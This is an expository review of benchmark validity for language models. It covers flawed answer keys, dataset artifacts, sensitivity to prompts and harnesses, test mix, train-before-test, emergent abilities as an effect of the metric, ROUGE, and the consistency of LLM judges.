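A model that agrees with wrong answer keys unusually often may have seen them in training. On tests of which response is better, Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that rates responses, often to train other models) agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. Gema and colleagues noticed something similar in law and formal logic, where models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. Neither result proves that the models had memorised the answers, since a model could also have learned the bad rule that produced the label.

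### Parts of an ability that have no items

Reading a benchmark's items reveals what is missing only if the reader has a list of what should be there. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for comparing the items with what should be there. A user describes an ability in plain language, such as "write a function in Go". A language model writes a few sample questions of that kind, and the tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for similar ones. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another system's output, then removes items that are clearly irrelevant.

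Diddee and colleagues varied one detail of a request at a time and recorded what share of the retrieved items the judge considered relevant. The share was 87% for writing functions in Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. The imbalance was milder for stories, with 76% for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction. A company that writes its software in Go would learn little from a coding score based on these items, and it could not tell this from the label "coding".

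These percentages come from search results, not a count of all the Go items in the 20 suites, so a poor search could also produce a low figure. Diddee and colleagues found the same pattern with an ordinary keyword search, which makes that explanation less likely, but the same kind of LLM judge assessed relevance throughout. On one set of requests, that judge gave the retrieved items an average relevance of 0.88, while human judges gave them 0.58. The tool is therefore good for finding a suspected gap, but a person should read the items before drawing conclusions about its size.

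The tool also finds items that share little more than a topic with the request. A search for knowledge of Hinduism returned a HellaSwag item in which the model must continue a text about how to learn about ancient Hinduism. A model could do that well without knowing which god is associated with a flying elephant, a question from a dedicated test of Hindu knowledge. Some models that ranked highest on the dedicated test ranked near the bottom on the retrieved items.

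### What a corrected answer key can cure

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, sort bad items into four kinds: a wrong key, wrong grading, ambiguity, and what they call construct misalignment, where the item calls for some skill outside the intended construct. The first two usually add noise. Suppose a share e of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, at random, and a model knows the right answer to a share p of the questions. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, its expected score is

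(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) / 3.

If every error in MMLU were a wrong key, e would be 0.065. A model with p = 0.90 would then score 84.4%, and one with p = 0.93 would score 87.1%. Both scores would be too low, and the gap would shrink from 3 points to 2.7, but the better model would still be expected to score higher. Correcting the keys would restore the true scores.

Some of these errors are systematic. If the grading software rejects "$7.00", it penalises models that write prices that way, however good they are at arithmetic. Truong and colleagues cite a revision of GSM8K after which the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place. Better answer keys and grading can still fix these errors, because the questions themselves test the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

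An item in AIR-Bench shows a different problem, construct misalignment. The benchmark tests whether models refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. The item, written in heavy slang, asks for a graphic novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", to test whether the model will produce a negative stereotype of a woman. Some models interpreted "bird" as the animal rather than as slang for a woman, and their responses scored higher. The grading worked as intended and the preferred behaviour was reasonable, but the item rewarded misunderstanding the slang. Only rewriting or removing the item would help.

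The Afghanistan sentence needs the same treatment, and so does a coding test with hardly any Go, although the remedy there is to add items. In each case, someone first has to decide what the benchmark should measure. An expert can correct a wrong answer key in virology without having any view on what "language understanding" means, which may be why benchmark revisions have concentrated on answer keys.

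### Disagreement among judges, and faults that models share

Experts disagree about individual items, and an error rate does not show how much. Gema and colleagues had three people label the same questions in five subjects. Their agreement beyond chance on whether a question had any error was perfect (1.0) for formal logic, but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. The human judges of BenchBrowser's results agreed much less, between 0.10 and 0.29, mostly because they differed over whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant.

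Some of these disagreements have no obvious resolution. An MMLU question asks for the factors of 36 − 9x², and the key gives 9(2 − x)(2 + x). The reviewer for Truong and colleagues called the key incorrect because another option, (6 − 3x)(6 + 3x), also equals 36 − 9x². Many mathematics teachers would say that the key is right because "factor" means "factor completely".

Flagging methods miss some faulty items, and more expert time would not catch them, since experts read only what the method flags. These methods depend on differences between models. Before fitting their statistical model, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. They looked separately at those where every model disagreed with the key, which strongly suggests a mistake. But if every model shares the key writer's misconception, all of them are marked correct and the item appears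 sound. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, though even these will have learned from much of the same text.

The methods also depend on most items measuring the right thing. Suppose two thirds of the pairs in a bias test were like the Afghanistan item and one third contained real stereotypes. Well-informed models would consistently prefer the true sentence in the factual pairs, so results on those pairs would agree closely. The methods would then flag the pairs about real stereotypes. If a maintainer deleted them on that evidence alone, the remaining test would be very consistent, but it would measure general knowledge instead of bias.

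## Experiments that change the items or the way they are put to the model

A reader may suspect that a model could answer an item without the ability the benchmark is meant to test, but only an experiment can show whether models do. The researcher changes one design choice that the benchmark's makers left open or never defended, then retests the same models. If the scores change, the choice matters to anyone who quotes them, and if the ranking also changes, it matters to people who only want to know which model is better.

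Suppose that listing the answer options in a different order lowers every model's score by five points. Comparisons between models still hold because the ranking stays the same, but the change undermines a claim that one of them has learned 80% of college chemistry. Deciding which order gives the valid score requires an argument about what the benchmark should measure, because the experiment only shows that the scores differ.

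### Removing part of the item

In a partial-input test, researchers remove information that a test-taker should need. BoolQ's makers trained BERT on the questions without the passages, and it did little better than always answering "yes". SNLI, an older natural language inference dataset, did much worse on this kind of test. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption, called the premise, and asked them to write three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. A model is given a premise and one hypothesis, and must decide which of the three kinds the hypothesis is.

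Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It still classified 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which uses more varied texts, it scored between 52% and 54%, against about 35% for the most common answer.

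The clues came from shortcuts the crowd workers took. The quickest way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so words like "nobody" and "no" came to signal falsehood. For true sentences, people often replaced a specific word with a general one. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they paired a sample caption about two dogs running through a field with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly associated with true sentences. The example probably helped models guess the answers, though few people would think of it as a decision about what the benchmark measures.

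Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. That may be so, but a model that used only the same clues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so this one must often have used the premise as well.

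*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested whether NLI models ignore the premise when they are given it. It took items that a model could solve from the hypothesis alone and changed each premise so that a different answer became correct. Models that saw both sentences still used the new premise, even against strong clues in the hypothesis. Success on partial input therefore shows that a good score is possible without the rest of the item, but not that a model given the whole item ignores the rest.

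The failure of a partial-input model is also weaker evidence of a sound dataset than it appears to be. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes two altered versions of SNLI with trivial patterns that appear only when the premise and hypothesis are together. A model given both can get every item right without any inference, but the dataset looks sound because a model given only one fails. The word-overlap check by BoolQ's makers guarded against one such pattern.

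### HellaSwag without the beginning of the text

Each HellaSwag item has a beginning and four possible endings. The makers took the beginnings and correct endings from video descriptions and WikiHow articles, and used OpenAI's first GPT model to write the wrong endings. They kept wrong endings that fooled the models of the time but looked like nonsense to people.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the beginning of each item and ran ten models on the endings alone. On average, the models made the same choice as before on 68% of items. Random guessing would have matched the earlier choice only about 25% of the time. One of the larger models, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored about 84% with the beginning and 62% without it. Replacing the beginning with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results.

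The quality of the wrong endings explains much of this. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in the public test set. Its judgements agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. It found language errors in 24% of the correct endings and, for 69% of the items, in at least one wrong ending. For 85% of the items it found at least one absurd wrong ending, such as a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which a model can reject without knowing what the text was about.

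Some models may also have seen the items in training and recognised the correct ending. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the models also gave many of the same wrong answers with and without the beginning, and memorising the benchmark would explain only the right ones. The small model Pythia gave the same wrong answer both times on 39% of items, and the same right answer on 32%.

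A model may be able to reach the same ending either through the story or through the bad grammar of the alternatives, so the 68% figure does not mean that the beginning is useless for two thirds of the items. For Qwen, removing the beginning turned a right answer into a wrong one on 24% of items, so its score partly reflects its ability to follow a text. But its 84% has to be compared with 62%, not with the 25% expected from guessing. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag scores can be useful alongside other benchmarks, but object to using them alone to decide which model has the most common sense.

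They repeated the check on other benchmarks with a single model, Gemma 3 12B. PIQA questions are about how to do everyday physical tasks, and Winogrande items involve choosing which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

| Benchmark | Score expected from guessing | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

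Winogrande passes, since a model has no basis for choosing between its one-word options without the sentence. However, Gemma scored only 58.9% with the sentence, so its score could not drop much before reaching the 50% expected from guessing.

PIQA's result is harder to interpret. If one option involves hammering in a nail with a pillow, a model can reject it without being given the goal, but doing so still takes some of the physical knowledge PIQA was designed to test.

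### How models choose without a question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would score about 25%.

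They then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote before choosing an answer on ARC. The options for one item were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, on the grounds that the other three belong in a kitchen. The missing question was which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. The replacement removed the clue by making the options similar in kind, as guides to writing exams already advise.

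In other cases the models used scientific knowledge, for example to rule out a food chain in which spiders ate grass or to infer the probable question. When an ARC explanation included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if the model's answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues therefore reject the usual view that answering correctly without seeing the question always reveals a flaw.

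This evidence is weaker than the accuracy figures, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The explanations did pass three standard checks, including whether they mentioned clues that the researchers had planted. Balepur and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before, although no guess reproduced a question exactly. A high score without the question is therefore a good reason to inspect a benchmark's items, but the inspection is needed to determine whether the score reflects carelessly written options or well-informed guessing.

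### Three versions of the MMLU test

Even when the items stay the same, the harness can change the result. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. Three harnesses were in common use, and each determined a model's answer differently.

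1. The original program, from MMLU's makers, compares how probable the model considers each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counts as the answer.
2. HELM's program lets the model produce any text. If "Zygote" is more probable than any of the four letters, the model writes "Zygote" and gets no point.
3. The program from the research group EleutherAI, called the LM Evaluation Harness, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

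| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B ranked third with the first two programs and first with EleutherAI's. EleutherAI's program raised GPT-NeoX's score from roughly chance to 33.3%, so it was not simply stricter than the others. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring, because the prompts also differed slightly. For instance, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject.

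EleutherAI's volunteers soon changed their program to match the original. This made the scores comparable, but it did not settle which program measures knowledge best. The original is easier to defend as a test of which facts a model has learned, because a model that prefers the correct letter to the other three still gets credit even if it ranks an unrelated word higher. HELM's rule is more relevant when software will read the model's answers and expects a single letter. Hugging Face also suspected that limiting the choice to four letters might help weaker models too much.

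A shared program helps only if developers use it, and Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that they were still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. In response, the group tested models with one simple format and published every prompt and response. Hugging Face eventually moved to harder tests because models had caught up with its human baselines on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, as it explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

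### Option order, labels and wording

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) made small changes to MMLU, mostly one at a time, and ran 11 open models on each version. Some changes moved a model by as many as eight places in the ranking.

One experiment shuffled the answer options in three subjects, after rewriting options such as "all of the above" that depend on their position. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth. Llama 2 13B Chat gained 6.0 points and rose to fifth. The top two models kept their places. The published accuracies imply that 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, and ten of those pairs include Yi-6B or Llama 2 13B Chat. The three subjects together have only about 300 questions, so chance could easily move a score by two or three points, but it is a less likely explanation for a change of eight.

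The order of the options has nothing to do with chemistry, so a chemistry score should not depend on it. Other changes are less clear-cut. In what Alzahrani and colleagues call cloze scoring, the model receives the question with one option at a time and cannot compare the options. That is arguably a different task, so a change in the models' ranking may reflect a real difference in what they can do.

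Yi-6B also dropped to seventh or eighth under cloze scoring and when rare symbols replaced the letters A to D, while Mistral-7B moved by no more than one or two places on the full set of MMLU questions. Yi-6B may have dropped because its training fitted it closely to the usual format. Alzahrani and colleagues could not check this because Yi-6B's developer has not published the training data.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions with GPT-4o's help, ran seven models on six benchmarks, and where possible scored the models in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the first method compared the probabilities of the options, as in earlier studies. In the second, the model wrote out its answer and an LLM judge decided whether it meant the same as the reference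 answer. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the first method, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation of its scores was 28 percentage points under the first method and about half a point under the second.

Rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between prompts for the same four open models, where 1 means the same order under every prompt and 0 means no relation.

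| Benchmark | Probabilities of the options | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the 0.50 for GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA's questions) still means that the order often changed.

The experiment also changed both the way the models answered and the scorer. Results on MATH help to separate these changes, because there the models wrote out their answers under both methods and the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent formulas. The correlation was 0.96 with either method, which supports the view that crude scoring was the problem elsewhere.

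This is a good reply to claims that rewording a prompt makes scores swing wildly, but it does not fully answer Alzahrani and colleagues, because the 12 prompts varied the wording and the option labels, not the order of the options. A stable average can also hide answers that change with the prompt. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The verdict, right or wrong, was the same every time for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the remaining GPQA Diamond questions, the gains and losses from changing the prompt largely cancelled out in the average. This inconsistency is less of a problem for someone comparing averages than for someone relying on a single answer.

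The newest models in this experiment, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from early 2025. Much stronger models have replaced them, and these effects may not be the same size in the newer models.

### A different mix of questions

Benchmark makers also choose how many questions to include on each subject. A small calculation shows why this can decide a ranking. Suppose model A answers 80% of humanities questions and 60% of science questions correctly, and model B answers 70% and 68%. If a share w of the test is humanities and the rest is science, their scores are

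A = 0.80w + 0.60(1 − w) and B = 0.70w + 0.68(1 − w).

With w = 0.25, B wins by 68.5% to 65%. With w = 0.55, A wins by 71% to 69.1%. Existing benchmarks differ in w by about this much. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and more than half of MMLU. Both are used as summaries of general ability.

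BenchHub collects 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages and labels them by subject, skill and cultural focus. The BenchHub paper tested 15 open models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean items. It then ran 100 simulations that drew test sets of 1,000 items under four rules: at random, in fixed proportions by subject, in the proportions of the benchmark MixEval, and in those of Chatbot Arena.

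A model's score differed by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean between its best and worst rule. The researchers also compared each model's rank under each pair of rules, which made 90 comparisons per language. The model's typical rank differed by more than chance would explain in 48 of the English comparisons and 49 of the Korean ones. However, 100 simulations are enough to detect very small shifts, which can occur without changing the overall ranking much. The size of the problem is clearer from a comparison of subjects, in which 29.5% of the pairs of models changed order between science and "art and sports".

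Some mixes of test items are easier to defend than others once the model's intended use is known. BenchHub built an English test for a legal chatbot from law items that call for reasoning and free-form answers. The top model was Qwen3-30B, whereas a general mix had favoured the larger Qwen3-Next-80B. The legal test is more relevant to a law firm, provided its items resemble the firm's work. Benchmark makers have no comparable basis for deciding how much of a test of general ability should cover the humanities. The items' labels are also imperfect, since the model that assigned them got the subject right about 87% of the time in a check.

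### Training every model before the test

Changing the format and content of a benchmark does not address the problem Hardt raised, that some language models have had more practice at its task than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They do not regard it as cheating, as they do training on the test items themselves. They introduced the remedy that Hardt favours, training models equally before testing them.

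In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) first ranked 61 open models as released on each of 24 benchmarks that come with training items, including BoolQ, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The models came from six families, and none had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers then trained every model separately on each benchmark's training items, producing 1,464 trained models, and ranked them again.

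Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order, so the average agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of model pairs to 88%. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had one of the largest gains, with its average τ with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

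Unequal preparation thus seems to account for much of the disagreement between benchmarks. It is less clear that the trained scores better measure the abilities the benchmarks are meant to test. If they did, benchmarks for the same ability should agree with one another more than with benchmarks for other abilities. Before training, the common-sense benchmarks had an average agreement of 0.68 with one another and 0.63 with the question-answering benchmarks. After training, they agreed less with one another (0.76) than with the question-answering benchmarks (0.81). The mathematics benchmarks instead became more distinct, with agreement of 0.84 between the two of them and at most 0.77 with any other category, though this result comes from a single pair of benchmarks.

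Zhang and colleagues interpret the trained scores as a measure of a model's potential. They find that a single factor dominates this potential and rises with the computing used to train the model. They also have evidence that the extra training did not create the new order. They could largely predict the later rankings of models without instruction training from how well each model predicted ordinary text beforehand (average τ of 0.78), though the prediction was much weaker for instruction-trained models (0.51).

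Training on a benchmark can also teach models to exploit its faults. HellaSwag's training items presumably contain the same sort of clumsy wrong endings as its test items, and the classifier that did well on SNLI learned its clues from SNLI's training set. If every model is trained equally to use such clues, rankings may become more consistent without measuring common sense any better. Repeating the partial-input tests on the trained models would help show how much this matters.

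A model's potential and its performance as released are different constructs, and a buyer may need to know either. If model A scores 60% as released and 75% after training, while model B scores 65% and 70%, a company that will use the model as released should prefer B, and one with plenty of its own training examples should prefer A. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

Many newer benchmarks have no training items for this method to use, and some companies do not readily let outsiders train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the first problem by adapting each model without a separate training set, through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, then agreed much more closely, as they had with ordinary training.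 Reinforcement learning also changes the model, so the problem of access remains.

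## Experiments that change the scoring or the averaging

A benchmark score comes from marking a model's responses and combining the marks. Researchers can test this stage on its own by keeping the responses fixed and changing the metric, the judge or the averaging rule. Any change in the score then comes from the measurement rather than the model's performance.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems to be missing from small language models and then appears abruptly in larger models of the same family. Emergent abilities matter for safety because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the metric.

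Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If the metric gives a point only when all ten steps are right, the expected score is p¹⁰. If it counts mistakes instead, the expected count is 10 × (1 − p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
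| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two mistakes from the average ten-step answer but barely changes the all-or-nothing score. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake, yet the score rises from 0.35 to 0.90. A family of models that improves steadily will therefore seem to fail for a long time and then suddenly succeed. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 gets only about one answer in a thousand fully right and will probably score zero on 200 items.

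Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them, the improvement became smooth. Adding test questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance.

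They also looked at jumps that other researchers had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps occurred under just two metrics: exact match, and whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, so this is stronger evidence than it would be if nearly everything were scored with those two. When they rescored multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA, a family of Google models, using the probability the model gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

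A second count is easier to dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula to detect jumps in scores and found possible jumps under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the formula's threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

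Later experiments suggest that the metric does not explain every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Performance rose sharply once the models' error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level, under both accuracy and continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers from different random starting points fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, again under a continuous metric. Schaeffer and colleagues had called some claimed jumps mirages without ruling out real ones in language models.

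### When only a fully correct answer will do

A smoother metric is not necessarily better. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replies that people want exactly correct answers on many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei, who helped to define emergent abilities, would welcome a smooth metric that predicted when models will start giving exact answers, but had not seen good evidence of one.

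Long tasks make this reply stronger. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistake falls to one half. If per-step accuracy is constant and the model never corrects itself, the answer is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This gives about 7 steps for p = 0.90, 14 for 0.95 and 69 for 0.99. The difference between 0.95 and 0.99 matters to a user who wants a model to carry out a 50-step job, even though it looks small on a test of single steps.

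The same experiments show why long-task scores should not be calculated from short-task scores. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. Models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier mistakes, except for models that reasoned before answering.

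Exact match is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a model can do arithmetic unsupervised, but its scores are hard to defend as evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. Benchmark makers need to state which of these claims the metric is meant to support.

### ROUGE and human ratings of summaries

Summaries have no single correct wording, so exact match is useless for them, but ROUGE's count of shared words can also mislead. If the reference summary is "The council rejected the plan", then "The council approved the plan" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8 on the simplest version of ROUGE. The accurate summary "Councillors voted the proposal down" shares only "the" and scores 0.2.

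*References Matter* (2025) compares ROUGE and other automatic metrics with human ratings of summaries. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Four language models wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. For individual summaries by the models, the metrics had little or no correlation with the ratings. Correlations were somewhat higher for an earlier collection of news summaries, written mostly by weaker systems.

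This may be partly because the four models were all good. Each averaged more than 4 out of 5 on every criterion, which left little variation for any metric to track. But people choosing between current models are also comparing good models, so the result is still relevant to them.

The choice of reference also affected the rankings. The researchers repeatedly drew different human-written references for the same documents and ranked the systems again. When they used one reference per document, as most summarisation datasets do, ROUGE rankings from different draws often agreed only weakly or moderately. Agreement was much stronger on a dataset of very short summaries, and it generally improved with more references. Benchmark makers who publish one reference per article are therefore making a choice that can determine the ranking, usually without knowing it. ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent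 summarisation papers the researchers surveyed.

In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries of patents by six models. Three of the models mostly copied long phrases, which gave them high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity. The study focuses on evaluation without reference summaries, so its results may not apply to ROUGE as it is usually used. HELM, which did use references, had also found that its automatic scores missed differences in quality.

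### Asking the same judge twice

Many newer benchmarks replace word counting with an LLM judge. In Arena-Hard, for instance, a judge model picks the better of two answers to a difficult prompt. In October 2026, Louise Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* tested how much the result depends on the judge's instructions and how much it varies when the same evaluation is repeated with nothing changed.

Yorke took 500 Arena-Hard prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, with fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. A third OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Each time it gave one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and counted the prompt as a win, loss or tie for GPT-4.1 mini. The overall score runs from 0 to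 100, where 50 means the two models are level.

The experiment varied three parts of the instructions:

- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own, which include helpfulness and concision, or a version that put accuracy first.
- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned only the verdict.
- The instructions either described the task as coding assistance or gave no description.

All combinations of these make eight setups. Yorke ran each one twice on the same day, and the default setup a third time. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which should minimise randomness.

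The three default runs gave totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, a range of about one point. But an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between each pair of runs. The total changed little because these changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

A change of instructions therefore has to be compared with an unchanged rerun. The last column of the table is the share of outcomes that differ from the default, minus the average rerun rate of the two setups. For the verdict-only setup, this is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2.

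| Setup | Average score | Outcomes changed by a rerun | Outcomes that differ from the default | Excess over reruns, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 21.2% | – | – |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 17.7% | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Verdict only, coding description | 49.9 | 7.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 |
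| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.5 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | 49.7 | 3.4% | 44.3% | 32.0 |

Putting accuracy first barely changed the total but changed more outcomes than a rerun did. Asking for the verdict alone changed both the total and the outcomes, mainly because the judge declared ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. This setup also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the experiment does not show that the missing reasoning caused the difference. Across all 17 runs, only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome.

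Most of these changes are moves into or out of a tie. Rerunning the default setup reversed the winner on only 2.0% of prompts. The scoring rule explains a small part of the changes. If the judge calls a tie in one answer order and slightly prefers an answer in the other, the average is half a point and the prompt counts as a win. Treating those cases as ties reduces the share of prompts that change on a rerun only to 19.3%.

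The rate is still probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal published results, which makes close calls common. A study from about the same time, which Yorke cites, reran four judges and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. Yorke also had almost no reference answers, so the experiment shows how often verdicts change but not which ones are right.

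### Accurate judges with different habits

Another October 2026 study did compare judges with an outside standard, human ratings, and its results are more reassuring. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Combining the models with three prompts of increasing detail and four rating scales produced 120 judges for each task. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. Errors on single sentences were larger, especially for toxicity, where the human raters also disagreed more.

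Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale that ran from −3 to 3. A judge may give a harmless sentence a 0 because zero suggests "neutral", but when the score is converted to the 1–7 scale, that 0 becomes a 4, the rating for a moderately toxic sentence. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem. The researchers had human ratings for comparison, so they can say that one choice was worse than another.

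They also gave the judges the correct answers and asked them to mark 600 responses to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but some erred mostly by accepting wrong answers and others mostly by rejecting right ones. Accepted wrong answers made up 81.3% of the errors under the shortest prompt and 52.4% under the longest. Switching to another model could change this share by as much as 56.1 percentage points.

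Two equally accurate judges can give the same model different scores. Suppose a model answers 300 of 600 questions correctly, and each judge makes 24 mistakes, so both are 96% accurate. If the first judge wrongly accepts 24 answers, the model scores 54%. If the second wrongly rejects 24, the model scores 46%. Each judge's errors all shift the score in the same direction, so they do not cancel in the total as the random changes in Yorke's reruns do, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help.

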